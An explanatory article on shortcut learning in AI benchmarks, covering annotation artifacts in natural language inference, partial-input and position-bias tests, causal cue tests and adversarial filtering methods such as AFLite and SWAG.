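# Shortcut learning in AI benchmarks, and how to tell whether an adversarially hardened benchmark is harder in a meaningful way

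## What a benchmark score is meant to show, and how shortcuts break it

A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing AI models. It is made up of items, each of which is one test question with its input, any answer options, and an answer key, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. The usual score is accuracy, the share of items on which a model's answer matches the key. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to follow progress. Through shortcut learning, a model can reach a high score using cues that the benchmark's makers did not intend, such as the wording of the answer options, and the score then overstates what the model can do. A common remedy is hardening, which means changing or selecting items so that models score lower. It is easier to lower scores than to tell whether the harder test is a better one.

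### From a score to an ability

An accuracy score should be reported with a baseline for comparison. One baseline is chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four answer options and 33.3% with three equally common labels. When some labels are more common than others, always choosing the most common one scores higher than guessing, so this majority baseline is the fairer comparison.

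A benchmark score is useful mainly as evidence of a broader ability, called the target ability. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) call the strength of that evidence construct validity, a term from psychological testing. They divide the inference from score to ability into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim based on the result. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Bean and colleagues find GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but ask for more clarity when readers use the same score to support a broader claim about logical reasoning. Of the 445 benchmarks in their review, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty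 estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A benchmark can also stop being informative because every strong model does well on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below the ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. By this index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks show high or very high saturation (0.7 or more).

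That count depends on how the standard error is calculated. For an accuracy s on n items, it is ordinarily √(s(1−s)/n), but Akhtar and colleagues replace n with √n so that a few enormous test sets do not dominate the analysis. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a benchmark of 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 93%. By the ordinary formula, the gap is about six standard errors and the saturation index is practically zero. With √n, the gap is 0.6 standard errors, the index is 0.70, and the benchmark counts as highly saturated. When they tested the effect of the substitution, the ranking of benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore less sensitive to this choice than the "nearly half" figure. Saturation on a valid benchmark may simply mean that the models have mastered the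 task.

### Shortcut learning

A high benchmark score is misleading when the model earned it by using a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of decision rule that give the right answers on training data. Overfit rules fail on new examples from the same source. Shortcuts work on those examples but fail when the source changes. The third kind works in both cases. Shortcuts are hard to notice because most benchmarks test only on new examples from the same source.

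Their toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners and slightly smaller. At least three rules fit these pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels. All three would also fit any further pictures from the same source, so more of them would not show which rule the network had learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes. They had expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training data marked shape as the right answer.

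For work on benchmarks, it is more convenient to use "shortcut" for the cue that such a rule relies on. A shortcut is then a cue that predicts the benchmark's answer key but is not part of the target ability.

A cue can do harm even when another feature predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features, one that indicated the right label 90% of the time and another that did so 85% of the time, and amplified the second feature's signal 64-fold relative to the first. Networks trained on these data relied on the less predictive feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models were relatively free of this bias, but one hidden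 layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and extra depth made it worse.

### Natural language inference, a historical case

Natural language inference (NLI) was for years a standard test of whether a model understands language. Each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis. The model has to decide whether, given the premise, the hypothesis is definitely true (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). The task appears to require reading the premise.

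The two largest datasets of the time, SNLI with about 550,000 pairs and MultiNLI with about 425,000, came from crowd workers, who saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The workers fell into habits that left patterns in the data, which researchers call annotation artifacts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) described several in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradiction, they used a negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and their example of entailment was "There are animals outdoors". Both "animal" and "outdoors" were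 among the five words most closely tied to entailment in SNLI.

To test how much the traces reveal, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier, which uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues did the same with a neural sentence encoder in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018).

| Accuracy without the premise (%) | Majority baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
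|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, other genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Poliak and colleagues tested a model given only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. On one of the six, which had been converted automatically from another language task, it reached 86.6%, above the best published result for models also given the premise (80.6%). On another converted dataset, it learned nothing. The largest relative gains came on datasets where people had written the hypotheses. But replacing human writers with language models does not remove the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on items that language models wrote.

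To estimate how much of a full model's score the artifacts explained, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into the items their premise-blind classifier got right ("easy") and the rest ("hard"). The best of three full models scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. They conclude that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but 72.7% is still more than double the chance level, so the model was making some use of the premise. The hard items were also selected because one classifier got them wrong, so they may be more ambiguous than average, which alone would lower every model's score.

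A premise-blind score shows that a cue exists in the data, but not that a model given the whole item relies on it. Testing for that requires items on which the cue gives the wrong answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built such a set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), to test for three rules of thumb they suspected models of using. The broadest, lexical overlap, treats any hypothesis made of the premise's words as entailed, so "The doctor was paid by the actor" would wrongly entail "The doctor paid the actor". A narrower rule requires the hypothesis to be an unbroken stretch of the premise, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". The narrowest requires it to be a complete grammatical unit of the premise, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept". Training on MultiNLI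 does little to discourage such rules, since its training set has 2,158 items that fit lexical overlap and only 261 that contradict it.

For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 items from each template, for a total of 30,000. They chose vocabulary that made every sentence plausible, and used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the relevant construction, so that errors could not be due to unfamiliar verbs. HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so chance accuracy is 50%.

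Four models that had done well on MultiNLI, including BERT, then a leading language model, were almost always right on HANS items where the rules of thumb gave the right answer. Where the rules misled, accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would have produced a score of about 50%, so accuracy that low shows that the models were following a rule. Crowd workers also found HANS hard, scoring 76% compared with 97% for linguists, but their errors fell evenly on both labels, unlike the models' errors. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like items to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS, which suggests that the failure came more from the training data than from the design of the networks. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the templates, since BERT's improvement extended to only some of the sentence types left out of the added data.

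These results concern older models, which were trained on thousands of items from the same dataset later used to test them. Current language models usually answer without such training, so the HANS figures don't show how they would perform.

### What a shortcut is not

A suspiciously high score from a newer model may come from memorisation rather than a shortcut, because the model's training text covers much of the web and may include the test items. Testing the model on new, unpublished items written by the same process distinguishes the two, since a shortcut would still work on them but memorised answers would not help.

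Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models by deleting every noun from the items and measuring how much of the above-chance score survived. (A model that drops from 90% to 70%, with chance at 33.3%, keeps 36.7 of its 56.7 points, or 65%.) Systems that answer directly kept 36–72% on MultiNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, an NLI benchmark whose writers set out to fool a model. The exception was a model that reasons before it answers, which kept 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI, though on only 400 items per task. The evidence went against memorisation as the explanation for the gap, even though MultiNLI is old and widely copied. In a public training corpus, they found the premises of 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's, so models kept less of their score on the benchmark with more exposure. They then assembled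 368 new items that no model could have seen. All eight models kept more of their score on the items in MultiNLI's style than on those written to avoid its known cues. This advantage reversed when they deleted function words, such as negations, instead of nouns.

Wrong answer keys are a different fault from shortcuts. A wrong key spoils an individual item, however the model arrives at its answer. As Gururangan and colleagues point out, an artifact does not make any single item incorrect. Every SNLI contradiction with "nobody" in it may be valid, but there are too many of them. Shortcuts tend to raise scores and key errors tend to lower them, so a benchmark with both can show an unremarkable average. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) read 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their study, had "failed", and found every one open to interpretation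 to some degree. On one of them, 31 of 100 human annotators chose the model's answer. They also found items where the model was marked correct for matching a key that most annotators rejected.

Shortcuts are hardest to distinguish from cues that belong to the task. Negation predicts contradiction in SNLI partly because workers overused it, but it also affects meaning, so deleting "not" from a hypothesis often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) uses a causal framework to distinguish features the label doesn't depend on from features it does, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks. Ignoring negation would make a model worse at inference. Using it becomes a shortcut when the model treats it as decisive regardless of the premise.

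### Spurious for what purpose?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) call a task a competency problem if no single simple feature, such as the presence of a word, gives any information about the label. Formally, for every feature xᵢ, the probability p(y | xᵢ) is the same for each label y. They argue that language understanding tasks are competency problems, and therefore that every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

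The definition comes with a statistical test. Suppose writers choose between two labels. Whenever a certain word turns up with the label they do not associate with it, they discard the draft with probability r and start again. The word will then appear with the favoured label in 1/(2 − r) of its occurrences, instead of the one half expected without bias. With r = 0.2 the share is 55.6%. The test statistic is z = (p̂ − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n), where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the unbiased share and n the number of occurrences. At 100 occurrences z is about 1.1, which is indistinguishable from noise, but at 10,000 it is about 11. Collecting more data from the same writers therefore does not reduce the bias, but it does make the bias easier to detect. In SNLI, a great many words failed the test, even with a strict correction for testing 28,000 words.

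Yet Gardner and colleagues' main example shows that whether a correlation counts as an artifact depends on the ability being tested. The word "amazing" is associated with favourable film reviews. They grant that it is a useful signal for someone who wants reviews sorted correctly, but it is a distraction for someone who wants to know whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, because the word can just as well appear under negation or in sarcasm. In a footnote, they also decline to count the pair "have" and "of" as an artifact, although it almost determines whether a prepositional phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy grammar to show that a feature can correlate with the label even if changing the feature would not change the label, and that a feature can be uncorrelated with the label even if changing it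 would. Correlations can therefore help identify possible artifacts, but confirming them takes knowledge of the domain.

SciTail, one of the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested, takes its items from school science questions. One hypothesis is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and a model that knows some biology can answer "entailment" without the premise. That knowledge is not a shortcut if the benchmark is meant to test knowledge of science, but it is if the benchmark is meant to test whether a model can judge what follows from a given text. Replacing the premise with one about volcanoes would change the correct label to neutral, even though the fact about chromosomes would still be true. Poliak and colleagues take a middle view, that background knowledge may be a fair part of understanding language but is hardly in the spirit of NLI. Benchmark makers, however, have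 to write down the target ability before anyone can say whether such knowledge is a shortcut.

### Why makers turn to hardening

The simplest way to harden a benchmark is a failure filter, which keeps only the items that a chosen model gets wrong. Makers usually harden a benchmark because it is saturated, because they suspect shortcuts, or both. But saturation and shortcuts are different problems. A benchmark without shortcuts will still saturate once models master its task, and SNLI had many shortcuts while the best models still had room to improve.

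A saturated benchmark lacks discrimination, the power to separate stronger models from weaker ones, and lower scores do not necessarily restore it. Suppose three models score 95, 94 and 93% on 1,000 items, and 41, 40 and 39% on 1,000 hardened ones. The gaps between the models are unchanged, but the standard error of each score has doubled, from about 0.75 points to 1.5, so the models are harder to tell apart. In the terms of Akhtar and colleagues, the benchmark has gone from saturated to stagnated.

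Filtering can also leave shortcuts in place or introduce new ones. Gururangan and colleagues observe that removing every SNLI contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it now predicts that the answer is not contradiction. A model that had learned the old cue would score lower on the remaining items, even though none of them requires more inference than before.

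## Finding out whether a benchmark can be solved by shortcuts

Someone who hardens a benchmark without knowing its shortcuts cannot tell whether the harder version still has them. Of the several ways to look for shortcuts, it makes sense to start with those that take almost no effort.

### Trivial rules

The simplest test is to answer every item by a fixed rule that requires no understanding, such as always choosing the first option or always choosing the longest. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) applied such rules to 11,990 four-option legal questions that Ukraine's judicial qualification commission published for candidates to the appeal courts. Always choosing A, the most common position of the correct option, scores 28.9%. Choosing the longest option scores 27.8%, and choosing the option with the most words scores 30.1%. These rules do only slightly better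 than the 25% expected from guessing, although with so many items even a three-point gain is too large to be luck.

A rule can also use text from outside the benchmark. To check whether the examiners had copied the correct options from statutes, Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of items exactly one option turned up, and it was the correct one 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov multiplies the two figures to get an accuracy of 12.8%, which is below chance, and concludes that quotation does not explain how the answers can be guessed. But this calculation counts every item with no match or several matches as wrong. Guessing at random on those items would raise the overall score to about 33%, better than any of the other rules. Ovcharov's second reason for doubting quotation is that, in a pilot of 199 items, two language models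 that saw only the options did not do reliably better when the correct one was statutory text.

Trivial rules are worth trying on benchmarks of any format. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that in some benchmarks for locating where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong, "the last step" is almost always the right answer.

### Simple classifiers and a fake-news corpus

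The next step is to train a simple classifier on surface features or on the items' metadata. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, did this for a popular corpus of real and fake news. The corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles from Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers flagged. Published classifiers often score above 98% on it, which is odd because judging whether a claim is true usually takes evidence from outside the article.

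Verma mostly reports F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of articles the classifier labels fake that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that the classifier catches). All results below are for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier.

| What the classifier had to work with | F1 |
|---|---|
| The subject field alone, with no article text | 1.000 |
| The article text as distributed | 0.994 |
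| The text without duplicates or the agency's name | 0.981 |
| The same, with only 543 training articles (2%) | 0.933 |
| The same, without the 1,000 most telling words | 0.926 |

The subject field gives a perfect score because the real articles use two subject labels and the fake ones use six others. Any study that left this field in its data was not measuring anything about the text. The text also had flaws. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones, and 19.4% of the test articles were also in the training set. Removing both flaws lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so neither explains the high scores. House style still separated the two classes. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to real articles, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to fake ones. No short list of words accounts for the difference in style, so deleting words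 does not remove it.

The good score from 543 articles shows that the signal is easy to learn, but this is only grounds for suspecting a shortcut, because some legitimate tasks are easy to learn too. A better test is to change where the test articles come from. When Verma trained on some subjects and tested on others, the best linear classifier's F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of that fall came from a change in class proportions. Fake articles made up 46% of the ordinary test set but only 12% of the new one, and F1 drops when the class it tracks becomes rarer, even if the classifier is no worse at telling the two classes apart. When the test set was resampled to restore the original proportions, F1 was 0.943, so the real loss was about 5 points rather than 18. Splitting the articles by date made almost no difference, presumably because house style changes slowly.

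Using a larger model, the small pretrained language model DistilBERT, did not help. It scored 0.999 on the ordinary split and 0.689 on the split by subject, again with the original proportions. It had scored 0.9995 on validation data from the training subjects, so the usual check before testing did not reveal the problem. Verma also trained the models on the whole corpus and tested them on the 1,267 statements in the test split of LIAR, a separate dataset of fact-checked political claims. All of them did worse than always guessing the most common label, which scores 56.4%. Some of that failure may be due to length, since the LIAR statements average 18 words and the articles average 415.

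As a control, Verma shuffled the labels and reran the pipeline, and performance fell to chance. This control is worth copying because a bug that leaks labels looks just like a shortcut. The linear experiments took about twelve minutes in total on one processor.

### Hiding the question from a strong model

Simple classifiers miss cues that take some knowledge to spot, so the partial-input test for a multiple-choice benchmark is to give a strong language model the options without the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tried this in *Artifacts or Abduction* with four open models on three benchmarks, and the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The highest score was 58.5% on HellaSwag, a commonsense test with four options per item. HellaSwag was also the only one of the three in which people had written the correct options and a model the wrong ones, so differences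 in style may have given the answers away. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that a newer model, GPT-5, scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science benchmark, without seeing the questions.

The result depends heavily on which model is tested. Given only the answer options for the same 400 Ukrainian legal items, Amazon's Nova Pro scored 25.5% and GPT-5.6 scored 52.4%. Anyone who had tested only Nova Pro would have concluded that the options contained no clues to the answers. Models also differ in which items they can answer, so *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice items, uses a majority vote of three strong models.

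Prompting even a strong model with only the answer options gives just a lower bound on how well shortcuts can do on a benchmark, because training on the options can raise the score. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models prompted with the options alone scored lower on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, than on the original. After training on options alone, the order reversed, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images with ten options each, a model trained this way reached 51% without the image or the question.

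The wording of the prompt matters less. Ovcharov tried five versions, and GPT-5.6 scored between 46% and 52% on all of them. Some models refuse to answer when they aren't shown the question, and counting these refusals as wrong would hide a shortcut. Balepur and Ravichander's team scored invalid answers at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing, while Ovcharov excluded them.

How much the options reveal about the answer depends on how the examiners write them. One Ukrainian item asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is "perform various everyday transactions". A lawyer would recognise the correct option from the civil code without seeing the question. In LEXam, a set of Swiss law exams, the four-option items have options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 and Claude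 Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these items without the question, close to chance.

### Position habits and the forced-placement test

A model that isn't shown the question can beat chance by favoring one answer position, without using the content of the options. In one of Ovcharov's runs, on 8,128 items, the small model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, higher than ten of the other twelve models. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29.0% of the items. If a model chooses position j in a share qⱼ of its answers, and the correct option is there in a share gⱼ of the items, its expected score from position preference alone is Σqⱼgⱼ. For Llama this is 28.7%, only half a percentage point below its actual score.

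Subtracting the model's position bias from its score is a reasonable correction when each item has been run only once. The forced-placement test removes this bias by design. It uses four versions of each item, with the correct option in slot A, B, C and D in turn and the wrong options in their original order. The model answers every version without seeing the question, and aⱼ is its accuracy when the correct option is in slot j.

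Suppose the model's choices ignore what the options say. Moving the options around then cannot affect its choices, so it picks slot j at the same rate qⱼ in every version. With the correct option in slot j, it is right exactly when it picks slot j, so aⱼ = qⱼ. And since it always picks one of the four slots, the rates add up to 1:

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 1

The average of the four accuracies is therefore 0.25, however strongly the model favors certain answer positions. A model that always answers A scores 100% in one version and 0% in the other three. With k options, the sum is still 1 and the average is 1/k. If the sum is reliably above 1, the model must be using the content of the options.

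Ovcharov ran the test on 400 items that had survived a filter against a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Average (95% interval) | Gap between best and worst slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 0.271 (0.239–0.304) | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 0.357 (0.325–0.389) | 0.528 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 0.502 (0.461–0.542) | 0.085 |

Nova Pro's average of about 0.27 is indistinguishable from chance. Sonnet has by far the strongest position bias. It was right 12% of the time when the correct option came first and 65% when it came last, but its average of about 0.36 shows that it also used some of the content. GPT-5.6 has almost no position bias and was right about half the time wherever the correct option was. Shuffling the options, the standard remedy for position bias, would therefore not remove whatever GPT-5.6 was using.

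The four answers to an item are not independent, so the interval has to be based on 400 items, as Ovcharov's is, not 1,600 answers. Replies without a readable choice need separate treatment because they pull the sum below 1. Once those are accounted for, a sum well below 1 is as informative as one above it, since it means that something in the options draws the model away from the correct one. A sum of exactly 1 is weaker evidence, because a model could be drawn to the correct option on some items and away from it on others.

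The test takes four runs per item. For existing results, a statistical model can estimate an AI model's preference for certain answer positions separately from its ability. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 189 AI models on 14 benchmarks.

### Editing a suspected cue

A partial-input test shows that the visible part of an item contains a cue to the answer, but doesn't identify the cue. If researchers suspect a particular cue, they can then change it without changing the correct answer and see whether the model's answers change.

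Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested negation this way in natural language inference. They added a clause such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. The clause is always true, so the label stays the same, but a model that associates "not" with contradiction may change its answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. A good part of this drop may be a reaction to strange text, because accuracy also fell to 67.4% with another edit that repeated harmless phrases such as "and red is red" five times. An edit test therefore needs a control edit that is equally strange but does not contain the cue.

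Reversing a cue is more informative than removing it, because a model that relies on the cue should then make a particular kind of mistake. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) added the word "honestly" to restaurant and business reviews. In the training data, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, all of the five-star reviews, and some of the reviews in between. BERT, trained to predict the stars, scored 63.4% on test reviews with the same pattern and 36.4% when the pattern was reversed. This shows how closely a model can follow such a cue, but it doesn't show how common the cue is in real reviews, because the researchers planted it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes a similar edit to records of failed agent runs, moving one cue and leaving the error where it was.

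### Why success without the question is not proof of reliance

A model that can answer without seeing the question may still use the question when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They selected items that a simple or premise-blind model had got right, because these were likely to contain artifacts. They then rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis as it was. In one item, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", and the original premise had her walking an ox in a green field. The new premise had her riding the ox in the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment.

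A model relying only on the hypothesis would keep giving the old label. For five of the six possible label changes, RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on the original data, gave the new label on 76–90% of the edited SNLI items. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so on only 42%. The model was therefore using the premise, though less well for some label changes than others. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning sign that models might be ignoring part of the item.

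Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions without writing anything new. They searched six commonsense datasets for pairs of questions in which the correct answer to each was a wrong option for the other. Both questions in a pair get those two answers as their only options, and a different one is correct each time, so a model that ignores the question can score no better than 50%. Twelve models ranked nearly the same on the resulting 820 questions as on the original ones (a rank correlation of about 0.9). This is good evidence that none of them owed its rank to the options alone. It is weaker evidence about their scores, because the ranking would also stay the same if all the models relied on the options to a similar degree.

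In the 2024 experiments, Balepur and colleagues investigated how models choose correct answers without seeing the question. To check for memorised answers, they replaced all four options with copies of the correct one, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. They found no strong evidence of memorisation. They also asked a model to guess the missing question from the options. In 43 cases where its guess made sense and led to the correct option, the guess matched the meaning of the real question 42% of the time.

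In 2025, Balepur and colleagues read 180 passages of reasoning that three newer models wrote while answering ARC items without seeing the questions. Some strategies were shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or inferred what the question must have been. Shallow reasoning was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, though these passages passed some basic consistency checks.

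This is a better defense of the models than of the items, because an item that a model can solve this way may still be faulty. Whether it is depends on the target ability, as with the chromosome item in SciTail. Faulty items are sometimes easy to repair. The question in one item was which object could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, a model correctly chose the engine as the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer got the item right.

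### Why failure is not a clean bill of health

A low partial-input score is even easier to misread. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset that was trivial to solve, but whose shortcut no partial-input test could detect. They put one code word in each premise (A, C or E) and another in each hypothesis (B, D or F). A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral and A with F meant contradiction, and C and E had their own combinations. Each code word appeared with all three labels, so a single code word didn't help predict the label. A model that saw both code words could label every item correctly without understanding the sentences.

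Something similar happens in real data. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 70.1%. When Feng and colleagues also gave it the last noun of the premise, it scored 74.6%, which amounts to solving 15% of the items that had counted as hard. In one of these items, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the extra noun was "camera". People who appear with a camera in SNLI are usually smiling at it, so the classifier correctly answered "contradiction". A test that hides the whole premise can't detect this cue.

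A partial-input test can therefore rule out only shortcuts that are in the visible part and that the chosen model can use. Testers can check for more shortcuts by hiding different parts in turn and adding back small pieces of what is hidden, but they can't try every combination.

### Testing whether the model relies on the cue

Causal tests try to connect the two halves of the problem, the cue in the data and the behaviour of a particular model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole sequence for text classifiers:

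1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any item.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another part, with a correction for testing many patterns at once.
3. The classifier runs on items where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If it predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
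4. GPT-4o edits the pattern out of the items while trying to keep their meaning. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the correct label has not changed.
5. The pattern counts as a shortcut the classifier uses if the edits lower its predicted probability for the associated label by a significant amount.

On MultiNLI, ten patterns were selected for causal testing, including the familiar word overlap and negation. The tests found that BERT relied on nine of them but RoBERTa on only six, although both had been trained on the same data. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though it multiplied the odds of its label by ten. The data alone would not have revealed this, and a benchmark maker who deleted items by strength of correlation would have started with the wrong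 ones.

On two sets of film reviews, by contrast, the method confirmed none of the 13 patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because a sentiment classifier should use words of praise. But the classifiers may still be using those words. An edit that keeps a review favourable has to keep or add other favourable wording, which may be enough to leave the prediction unchanged.

The method has other limits. It can find only patterns that someone can write as a simple rule, which excludes the diffuse house style in the fake-news corpus. The edits change more than the target pattern, and they usually remove all the patterns that occur together, so the measured effect may overstate the effect of any one pattern. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The procedure also needs the classifier's probabilities, which many commercial language models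 do not provide. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the causal step only on BERT and RoBERTa.

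## Filtering out the items that models already solve

Some cues, such as the house style in the fake-news corpus, are too diffuse for anyone to list and delete. A failure filter deletes the items that a model already solves, so nobody has to know what the shortcut was. That model is called the adversary model.

### AFLite

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced it for a commonsense benchmark in which a model chooses which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, supplied the theory and tested it on larger datasets. On SNLI it works as follows:

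1. Train a language model (here RoBERTa) on a random tenth of the items, and discard those items. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Draw 50,000 of the remaining items at random, train a linear classifier to predict the label from the numbers, and let it label all the other items. Do this 64 times, with a new draw each time.
3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of its predicted labels that match the answer key. Only classifiers that did not train on the item count.
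4. Remove the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but no item that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left, and stop once fewer than 10,000 items reach 0.75.

In the first round, about 58 of the 64 draws leave out any given item. If 50 of the 58 classifiers trained on those draws label it correctly, its score is 0.86 and it may be removed.

The average predictability score of a set of items is the expected accuracy of such a classifier on items it has not seen. Ideally, a filter would search all subsets of a given size for the lowest average, but there are far too many to try. AFLite instead removes the most predictable items and scores the rest again, because each removal changes what the classifiers can learn. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1% on the remainder, compared with 62.6%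 after the full procedure. The procedure takes little compute because only the first step trains a large model.

| Accuracy on SNLI (%) | All items | Random training subset of the same size | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa without the premise | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| Human annotators | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |

AFLite reduced the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, but the random subset shows that this reduction explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The premise-blind score also fell a long way. It is hard to say how much of the shortcut is left, because the filtered set has many more neutral items than contradictions. Always answering "neutral" would therefore score above one third, and Le Bras and colleagues do not report that baseline.

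### SWAG and HellaSwag

AFLite's forerunner, used to build *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), replaced wrong answers instead of deleting items. *SWAG* has 113,000 questions based on video captions. Each gives the start of a scene, such as a woman sitting down at a piano, and four continuations, one of which is the real next caption. People who write wrong answers leave telltale patterns in them, as the SNLI workers did, so a language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each caption and a filter chose among them.

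The filter began with an arbitrary selection of wrong endings. In each round, it trained classifiers on 80% of the questions to tell real endings from generated ones. On the other 20%, it replaced up to two wrong endings per question that the classifiers easily rejected with candidates they rated more likely to be real. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then removed gibberish and endings that were as good as the real one. People scored 88% on the finished benchmark, and the best model of the time scored 59%.

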